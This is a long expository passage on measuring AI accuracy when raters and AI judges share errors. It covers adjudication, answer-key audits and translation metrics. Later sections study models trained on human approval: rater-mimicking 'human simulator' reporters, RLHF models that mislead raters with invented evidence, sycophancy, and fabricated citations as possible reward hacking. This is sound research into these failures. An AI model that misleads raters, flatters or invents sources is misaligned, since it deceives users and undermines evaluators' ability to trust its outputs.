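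Other successors try to drop the assumption of independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes go together. Their method did better than the classical methods on three data sets labelled by six AI judges, covering relevance, toxicity and summaries. But it assumes that the dependence takes a particular form. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that with no restriction on the dependence, votes alone cannot determine the judges' error rates. At best they give a range, and narrowing it requires outside evidence about the judges.

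Ameur and colleagues used a simulation to show how wide such a range can be. An agent succeeded on 52.5% of its tasks, and three judges with partly shared errors assessed it. Assuming the judges' errors were independent gave an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing for the amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to distinguish this agent from many others. In a real application, the researcher would not know how much dependence to allow for and could not work it out from the same three judges' verdicts.

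### Bounds on the accuracy of raters and AIs

Xu and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether the AI is more accurate than the average rater. They calculate the highest accuracy the raters could have and the lowest the AI could have. If the AI's minimum is above the raters' maximum, they certify the AI as superhuman on that task.

How often raters agree puts an upper bound on their average accuracy. Two raters agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right on items that another rater gets right as on items in general. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, so the average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement rate. For raters who are 85% accurate and make independent errors, the agreement rate is 74.5% and the upper bound is 86.3%.

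The strict version of the bound also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. With five raters, this raises the average agreement to 79.6% and the bound to 89.2%. Without self-agreement, the bound is smaller but holds only approximately, though the two versions converge as the panel grows. Errors that the raters share raise both versions, which makes it harder to certify an AI.

The AI's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the reference label, provided that, where the label is wrong, the AI is no more likely to give a wrong answer than the correct one.

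Xu and colleagues tested the whole procedure on their colour and shape pictures, varying how many of the ten raters they used. With small panels, the bounds were too loose to certify anything. The stronger of the two vision models passed both versions of the test with more than four raters for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker model was only slightly better than the raters at colours, and the lower bound on its accuracy stayed very close to the upper bound on theirs.

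They then applied the bounds to language tasks. The models are long out of date, but the results still illustrate the method's uses and limits. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, the best model scored 91.9%, above both the approximate bound for humans (87.9%) and the strict one (90.4%). With 10,000 test pairs, the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. On a set of sentences from film reviews that three raters had graded on a five-point scale, the best model scored 59.1%, below the approximate bound of 66.0%. This result doesn't show which was better, because the raters might have been less accurate than their bound and the model more accurate than its score.

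The certificate for the inference task depends on an assumption that Xu and colleagues could not test there, because the task had no independent set of correct answers. Unlike the vision models, the language models used for this task learned from human labels, so they could have learned the raters' errors too.

An AI that copies the raters' shared errors can be certified as superhuman while being worse than the average rater. Suppose that a large panel is always right on 80 of 100 true-or-false items, and that on each of the other 20 every rater has a 60% chance of being wrong. The average rater is right on 88 items, but the majority vote is wrong on all 20 of the hard ones. The raters agree with one another on 90.4% of items, so their accuracy can be at most 95.1%. An AI that reproduces the majority vote exactly scores 100% against it and passes, although its accuracy is only 80%. The assumption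 about the raters holds here, but the assumption about the AI fails because the AI never gives the correct answer when the reference label is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining a small set of correct answers to check for this.

### How far a few correct labels go

Correcting a score with a random sample of correct labels does not require independent errors. But Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the AI under test, using the judge's labels reduces the number of correct labels needed by at most half.

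The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between whether the AI was actually right on an item and whether the cheap label marks it as right. With an unlimited supply of cheap labels, the best unbiased method reduces the number of correct labels needed by a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them.

To see why the saving cannot exceed half, suppose an AI and a rater each make 10 errors on 100 true-or-false questions. In the most favourable case, the rater is right wherever the AI is wrong, so the rater's labels mark all 10 of the AI's errors. But the rater's own 10 errors fall on other questions, where the labels mark the AI's correct answers as errors. Half of the 20 apparent errors are therefore correct answers, and researchers still need correct labels to learn what share of the apparent errors is real. In this example, ρ² is 0.44.

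A short proof makes this general. Let b be the AI's accuracy, so that the variance of its true marks is b(1 − b). Convert each cheap mark into the probability that the AI is right, given that mark. If someone guessed the true marks at random according to these probabilities, their error rate would be twice the mean squared error of the probabilities. When the judge is no more accurate than the AI, Dorner and colleagues show that this error rate is at least 1 − b. The mean squared error is then at least (1 − b)/2, and

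ρ² ≤ 1 − [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1 − 1/(2b)

The limit is 44% for an AI that is 90% accurate and 49.5% for one that is 99% accurate. It never exceeds half.

Most cases are less favourable. If the AI's errors are independent of the rater's and the rater is 85% accurate, unlimited rater labels reduce the number of correct labels needed by 38% when the AI is 80% accurate, 15% when it is 95% accurate and 4% when it is 99% accurate. If the AI is right wherever the rater is right and on some other items too, the reduction is at most a ninth.

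Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in labels on real data, using models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving was often well below half. It exceeded half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced experts who had chosen the better of two answers, and the saving approached but did not reach half for some chatbots. Savings increased somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of a single answer. In earlier studies, such corrections rarely helped more than a 50% larger labelled sample would have, which is equivalent to saving a third of the labels.

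The limit does not apply if the judge is more accurate than the AI, which can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge who makes half as many errors as the AI could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to get more from a small labelled sample. They estimate an AI's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. The bias arises if the range misses the judge's true error rates. If a judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, the method would restrict the judge's detection rate to between about 67% and 87%. If it caught 160 of 200, the range would be about 76% to 83%. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods.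 A version that allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when correct labels were scarce.

The labelled sample also has to come from the AI under test. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents scored by a judge whose errors depended on the kind of attempt it was assessing. Correcting all four agents' scores with one set of error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Having people check a random sample of each agent's attempts kept the bias below 0.3 points.

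### AI judges as the extra raters

Other AIs are the cheapest source of a second or third set of verdicts, but they are likely to share errors with the AI under test. Suppose that two AIs and a human are each 85% accurate, that the human's errors are independent of the AIs' errors, and that the AIs agree with each other on 95% of items because they make most of the same mistakes. The three-judge formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 97% for each AI and 76% for the human.

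Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how common shared errors are. Their index, which resembles kappa, is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 when they agree completely. They asked nine models, without access to the correct answers, to mark free-text answers that 39 models gave to exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

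They also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful as independent checks when they improve.

Later studies also found that AI judges' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By a standard formula, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The level of disagreement within a panel can't reveal such cases, because a unanimously wrong panel shows as little disagreement as a unanimously right one, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes.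 In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models assessed health benchmark items that a specialised judging model had got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors.

Mistakes in the reference labels could account for some of these findings. Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and two models are always right. Both would score 95% and appear to make exactly the same mistakes, so their similarity on Goel and colleagues' index would be 1. As models improve, errors in the key make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes, so similarity would rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes did not become more alike. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect, but this does not rule out errors in the key,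 which can also occur on easy questions.

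## Re-examining the cases in dispute

When an AI and its raters disagree, researchers can have someone re-examine the item more carefully and decide which verdict is right. This process, called adjudication, has exposed many human errors in medical images, science exams and translations. But if the adjudicator examines only the disputes, the AI looks more accurate than it is, because the mistakes it shares with its raters are never found.

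### How adjudication works

An adjudicator judges a disputed item again, and the new verdict replaces the reference label. What the adjudicator needs depends on why the first verdicts differed. If the original rater made a slip, the same rater can look again. If the whole panel shares a false belief, the adjudicator needs knowledge that the panel lacked, or time to look it up. If several answers are acceptable, the adjudicator must be free to accept both verdicts or reject both. If the judges apply different standards, someone must choose a standard before a second look can settle the dispute.

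Raters often change their own verdicts on a second look. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in translated news articles and then reviewed a set of existing marks. Translators who reviewed their own marks deleted about 10% of them and changed about another 7%. They also added new marks, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. On the first pass, they had missed errors more often than they had marked false ones. When translators reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted 21 to 25%.

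Adjudicators should not know which verdict is the AI's, because they may side with the human rater if they distrust AI, or with the AI if they have heard that it is better. Riley and colleagues did not tell the translators whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an AI's. In a stricter design, adjudicators judge the case without seeing either verdict, which takes longer but prevents both verdicts from influencing them.

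### Why checking only the disputes inflates the score

Suppose raters judge 1,000 true-or-false items and get 850 right, while an AI gets 950 right. Both are wrong on 30 items. The table shows how many items are marked correct for the AI before and after a perfect adjudicator settles the disputes, and how many the AI actually got right.

| | Items | Counted before | Counted after | AI really right |
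|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | 830 | 830 | 830 |
| Only the AI right | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the raters right | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 980 | 950 |

The adjudicator decides 120 of the 140 disputes for the AI, which raises the AI's score from 86% to 98%. The AI's actual accuracy is only 95%, because the 30 errors it shares with the raters were never re-examined and still count as successes.

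If the adjudicator is perfect, the new score equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of items on which the AI gives the same wrong answer as the raters. The score cannot fall, whoever adjudicates, because the procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even deciding each of the 140 disputes by coin toss would raise the score to about 93%.

An adjudicator who holds the same false beliefs as the raters can leave the AI's score too low. If one of those beliefs caused 60 of the 120 errors that only the raters made, the adjudicator would side with the raters on those 60 items. The AI's score would rise only to 92%, below its true accuracy.

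Medical researchers know this practice as discrepant analysis. They used it widely to evaluate DNA-based tests for infections, which could detect cases that older methods missed. The epidemiologist William Miller described the bias in 1998, in an article subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right". Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, used a published example to show that the practice could considerably overstate a test's accuracy. Hadgu also objected on principle to giving a new test any part in deciding who has the disease, which discrepant analysis does by using the test's results to determine which patients are tested again.

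The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example with 220 patients in its guidance on studies of diagnostic tests. A new test and an older one agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine. A reference test, assumed to be correct, supports the new test in eight of the nine cases. If researchers change the older test's results in those nine cases to match the reference test, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree, and six of those seven have the disease. The new test detects 86.3% of patients with the disease, while the altered results would give a figure of 97.8%.

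Published studies have reported similar increases. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, researchers re-tested disputed samples with another method. For one of the two bacteria, the share of infected samples that the test detected rose from 91% to 100%, and the share of uninfected samples that it cleared rose from 96% to 100%. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers also investigated the disputed samples but did not use the results to recalculate the test's performance.

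Researchers can find out which judge is more accurate, and so whether an AI has passed the crossover point, by adjudicating only the disputes, provided that the adjudicator is reliable. In the 1,000-item example, the AI is right in 120 disputes and the raters are right in 20, so the AI gets 100 more items right overall, 950 against 850. Shared errors don't affect this difference because they lower both totals equally.

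But the disputed cases don't show how often either judge is wrong overall. The raters make six times as many errors as the AI in those cases (120 against 20), but three times as many across all cases (150 against 50). The FDA likewise accepts that re-testing disputed cases with a reference test can show which of two tests is right more often, but warns that the relative size of the difference remains unknown and may not carry over to other groups of patients.

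The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example, a sample of 200 of the 860 agreements would contain about seven shared errors. This gives an estimate of about 30 shared errors in total and an accuracy of 95%, plus or minus about two percentage points. If the sample contained no errors, up to about 1.5% of the agreements, or 13 items, could still be wrong. The adjudicator should see agreements and disputes mixed together, since anyone who knows that two judges already agree may check less carefully.

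This design requires 340 adjudications. Adjudicating 340 items chosen at random from the whole set would measure the AI's accuracy about equally well, but it would leave a margin of error of about three points on the difference in accuracy between the AI and the raters. Examining every dispute gives that difference exactly for these items.

### Audits of answer keys

Several research groups have re-examined the answer keys of widely used AI tests. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged items on which a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, and asked online workers to choose the label, the model's answer, both or neither. The workers judged the label wrong on 51% of the flagged items they reviewed.

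One of the ten sets was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels. The workers upheld the original label on 2,524 of these photographs (46%) and chose the model's answer on 1,428 (26%). On the other 1,488 they accepted both answers, rejected both or could not agree. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet. These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged items, and a wrong label was unlikely to be flagged if the model had made the same mistake.

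A 2018 study of eye disease by Krause and colleagues avoided this selection. Three retinal specialists graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and discussed those they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The AI's grades did not affect which photographs they discussed. The specialists' consensus differed from the majority vote of a panel of general ophthalmologists on 193 photographs. The most common reason, in 36% of these cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

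With the specialists' consensus as the reference, the ophthalmologists' majority vote found 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the other photographs. The AI found 97.1% and wrongly flagged 7.7%. If the majority vote had been the reference instead, every case that the AI found and the ophthalmologists missed would have counted as a false alarm. The AI missed fewer cases than the ophthalmologists but raised more real false alarms.

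The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions released in 2025, kept a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research assistants, later audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that used only text. An AI agent searched the scientific literature, and independent experts also reviewed answers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one interpreted the question.

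One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Researchers have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

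FutureHouse checked only the official answers, so its audit does not show how often a model was right. The models used to select the questions had all disagreed with the key, but they may also have been wrong on the questions where the key was wrong. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later checked a similar group of questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they combined experts' opinions.

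The way the organisers selected questions probably made wrong official answers more common. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the exam keeps only those a model appears to fail. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly will fail 190 of the 950 questions with a correct official answer. It will also appear to fail the other 50, unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author. The exam would then keep 240 questions, and 21% of them would have a wrong official answer, compared with 5% of those submitted. A more accurate model would make this share larger, reaching about half if the model were right 95% of the time.

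OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which automatic tests, rather than a human rater, decide whether an AI's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on this set. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of a particular solution and would reject other correct ones. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

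The key was thus defective in most of the disputed cases. The model's fixes in those 82 cases may still have been wrong, since a wrong fix can also fail a bad test. The review left out the problems that the model usually passed, where weak tests might have accepted wrong fixes. OpenAI also dropped the set because models had seen some of the solutions during training, so they could pass a test by remembering the expected answer. Agreement with the key is therefore weak evidence of a model's skill, even where the key is correct.

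### Machine translation, where the task is judging

Machine translation researchers evaluate both the programs that translate and the programs that score translations, known as metrics. They test metrics by how closely their scores match those of human raters. Over several years, they have also had people who were better qualified or had more information re-examine the raters' verdicts.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated news as well as people did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores human raters gave the system's translations and the scores they gave human translations. Careless rating makes this standard easier to meet, because noise in the scores hides real differences. The raters were bilingual workers hired online, who scored sentences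 one at a time without seeing the rest of the article.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-examined the claim with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. The raters saw the sentences in order, with the sentences before and after, and ranked the human translation against Microsoft's and Google's. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's. The researchers also preferred the human translation, but not by a statistically significant margin. The professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.254 against 0.130), although agreement was low in both groups.

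The raters' mistakes explain only part of the original result. About half of Microsoft's test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test, and translation tends to make sentences simpler. On these, Microsoft's system scored slightly but not significantly higher than the human translation. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the online workers' scores for only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better in these scores too. So the workers had noticed some of the difference, and the choice of sentences had helped to hide it.

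In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-examined translations from a 2020 competition on a much larger scale. Professional translators read whole documents and marked each error, with most major errors counting five points and most minor ones counting one. Their scores placed every human translation above every machine translation, in both English–German and Chinese–English. The competition's own raters had placed one human translation from Chinese last of nine, and a deliberately non-literal human translation into German last of ten. The professionals ranked that German translation third. Online workers had rated the Chinese–English translations for the competition, but researchers and translators had rated the English–German ones, so the problem was not limited to untrained raters.

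Changing the raters also changed the metrics' scores. Freitag and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare the metrics' ranking of the translation systems with the raters' ranking. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Average correlation of the metrics with | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters, machine translations only | 0.44 | 0.31 |
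| Professionals, machine translations only | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Original raters, human translations included | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Professionals, human translations included | 0.12 | 0.16 |

For machine translations, the metrics agreed more with the professionals than with the original raters, so judging them by the original ratings would have underestimated them. Almost all the metrics also matched the professionals better than the original raters did. When human translations were included, the pattern reversed. The professionals rated human translations clearly higher, but the metrics and the original raters often did not. This shared mistake made the metrics look better when judged by the original ratings. Each ranking covered at most ten systems, so many of these correlations could be due to chance, but the reversal occurred in both language pairs.

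Since then, metrics have begun to compete with the professionals. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, took one set of human annotations as the reference and scored the other human annotators and the metrics by their agreement with it. On the 2020 translations, professionals who used the same error-marking method as the reference annotators scored highest. On later translations, metrics often matched or beat the human annotators. For English–German in 2023, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors scored 94.5% at ranking translation systems, while three sets of human annotations made with the same error-marking method scored 93.5%, 93.2% and 88.9%. On individual translations from that set, the best metric scored 62.5% and the best human annotators 58.4%.

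Proietti and colleagues doubt that this establishes parity. The measure they used for individual translations favours metrics because they give more finely graded scores than people generally do. Some of the human annotations may have been poor. In the 2023 English–German set, most of the human annotators were in the same statistical group as BLEU, a simple measure of overlapping words, although the comparison covered only 145 passages. The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In the 2024 set, a metric that assessed only fluency did about as well as the human annotators, which suggests that the translations differed mainly in style.

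Proietti and colleagues also question whether a metric that ranks above human annotators judges better than they do. A metric may agree more closely with the reference annotators because it judges better or because it has learned their habits. One research team had already achieved exceptionally high agreement by training a metric to imitate the individual raters who produced the reference annotations. But simulations by Richie and colleagues showed that a model can also exceed human-human agreement because it is more consistent than the raters, so a higher rank could reflect a real advantage. Adjudication could help decide between these explanations. Experts would have to examine passages on which a metric and the annotators disagree, and a sample on which they agree, without knowing which verdicts came from the metric. Proietti and colleagues recommend related steps, such as using harder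 test sets and collecting several annotations per translation to reach a consensus.

### Adjudicators with AI assistance

An AI can also help the adjudicator by pointing out possible errors. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors produced training examples by inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describing them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

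CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The raters had accepted ChatGPT's answers, so a check limited to disputes would have missed these errors. But CriticGPT sometimes reported problems that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Riley and colleagues gave translators error marks from two AI systems to review. Across two language pairs, the translators deleted 25 to 29% of these marks and changed another 23 to 28%. They also added roughly twice as many marks as the AI had made, since it had found far fewer errors than people did. In nearly every comparison, the resulting annotations were closer than annotations made from scratch to human annotations that had already gone through a second review. The work also took 12% less time for Chinese–English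 and 2% less for English–German.

Their evidence of better quality is itself a rise in agreement. The groups they compared had different translators, and the reviewed annotations used as the standard contained no AI marks, so the groups could not have copied the same draft. But the translators could still have shared a mistaken habit from their training.

To find out whether existing marks swayed the translators, Riley and colleagues took one document for each language pair, chose one or two words at random that no annotator had marked, and labelled them as major errors. The translators deleted most of these false marks, but left 12.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators left many of the unchanged marks. The median translator left 8.8% and 13.5% unchanged, while one left 78.8%. The translators did not know where the marks had come from, so they were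 not deferring to an AI in particular. A false mark on a random word should also be fairly easy to reject. An AI's real mistakes may be more convincing, especially if the AI explains its reasons.

In the 1,000-item example, such deference has little effect on the disputed items. An adjudicator who accepted five of the AI's 20 wrong verdicts there would raise its score from 98% to 98.5%. The risk is greater for the 30 errors that the AI shares with the raters. If the assistant makes the same errors as the AI under test, it won't flag them, and an adjudicator who relies on the assistant may mark them correct. The sample of agreements would then seem to contain few errors, and the estimate of the AI's accuracy could rise from 95% back towards 98%.

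Adjudicators can reduce this risk by recording their own verdicts before they see the assistant's. Researchers can also plant false criticisms, as Riley and colleagues did, to measure how readily each adjudicator accepts them. To test for missed errors, researchers can add items on which both the AI and the raters are known to be wrong, and count how many of these errors each adjudicator catches with and without the assistant.

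## High agreement from an AI that reproduces its raters' mistakes

An AI can agree closely with its raters because it judges well, or because it predicts their verdicts well, including the wrong ones. When most raters make the same mistake, an AI that predicts their verdicts scores higher on agreement than one that judges correctly. Several studies have found that training an AI on human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate, although the best-known experiment had serious design flaws. Researchers can check for copied mistakes with items for which they know both the correct answer and the raters' usual error.

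### When training favours the wrong answer

Developers often train an AI on human labels and then test it on more labels from the same kind of people. Suppose these people rate the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and three out of four wrongly mark it false. An AI that also marks it false will match three quarters of the labels, while an AI that marks it true will match only a quarter. Training that rewards agreement therefore pushes the AI towards "false", even if the medical texts it has processed support the correct answer. If only one rater in four made the mistake, the same training would favour "true".

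An AI can copy a mistake that most raters make on a recognisable kind of item, but it can't copy a rater's random slips, because nothing about the item predicts them. Imitation can therefore remove people's inconsistency, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, and still preserve their shared misconceptions. A more capable AI may copy more of these shared mistakes, because it can better recognise which items mislead people.

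### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond in the vault by choosing plans that it predicts will look good on camera. Some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering.

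The developers therefore add a component, called the reporter, that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. If the AI's calculations include a theft, it reports that the diamond is gone.
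- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the AI's actions. If the fake would convince a person, it reports that the diamond is safe.

Let t(x) be the correct answer to question x, and h(x) the answer a person would give, which is used as the training label. A perfect human simulator gives h(x) and matches every label, while a perfect direct translator gives t(x) and matches only the labels that people got right. The two get the same score if people made no mistakes on the training questions, but a single mistake puts the human simulator ahead. More labels from the same people cannot reverse this, since those labels are also h(x).

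Developers could instead try to favour the direct translator by changing what training rewards. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among versions of events that fit what a person would see, so its answers would vary without revealing what had happened.

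Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce a human simulator, not that it always would. They think translating the AI's existing calculations is plausibly the more natural solution. But they count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong, so their argument shows only that labels don't determine which kind of reporter training produces. Experiments are needed to find out which kind real training produces.

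### What happens when AIs train for approval

Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this made two small language models more accurate or only more convincing.

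One model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Each experiment used 250 questions, and raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

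For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a specific one based on ratings of arguments about stories. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each program, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programming |
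|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programming model produced less readable code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent at least as much time on the new outputs as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

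In the programming experiment, too, a poorer standard agreed better with the raters. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with passing the two simplest tests, but 0.49 with passing the full set, which defined a correct program. Judged by agreement, an automatic judge that ran just the two simplest tests would therefore have looked better than one that ran them all.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later examined the code and found serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that during training the story model saw only about the first 482 tokens of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

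Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but switched to a newer language model, had it reason step by step and gave both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the language model couldn't learn to answer well, but it may not fully explain the original decline. The researchers did not repeat the human ratings or retest the other two cases.

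Wen and colleagues' results still show that raters accepted more wrong outputs after RLHF. But the story model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, so its results provide little evidence about an AI that could give the correct answer but gives the raters' answer instead. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

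Other work has found the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training, and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises that analysis and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

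An AI may also give up a correct answer when a rater objects to it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an observer cannot tell from the change of answer alone whether the AI corrected an error or deferred.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied a mistake that raters make when they don't check sources. Twelve versions of open language models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for these was false. Across all the questions, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models with only initial training and 56.7% for models with further training. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were, scored the further-trained models' answers higher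 86% of the time.

This pattern fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but Naboulsi does not consider that idea proved. The models might instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations. Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it was not. Testing the cause would require changing the reward during training.

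### Teaching ratings that looked better than human

An AI can also pick up raters' habits without being trained to persuade them. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) re-examined AI ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. Sixty-three trained raters had scored 13 aspects of the teaching from videos of the lessons. Hardy trained language models on these scores and transcripts of the lessons. On all 13 aspects, the models' scores correlated more closely with a human rater's scores than two human raters' scores did with each other.

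Hardy then measured generalizability, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between teachers rather than from differences between lessons or between raters' reactions. The table gives both measures for the four aspects Hardy analysed in detail.

| Aspect of teaching | Correlation with a human rater: humans | Correlation with a human rater: AI | Generalizability: humans | Generalizability: AI |
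|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Precision of mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Response to students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
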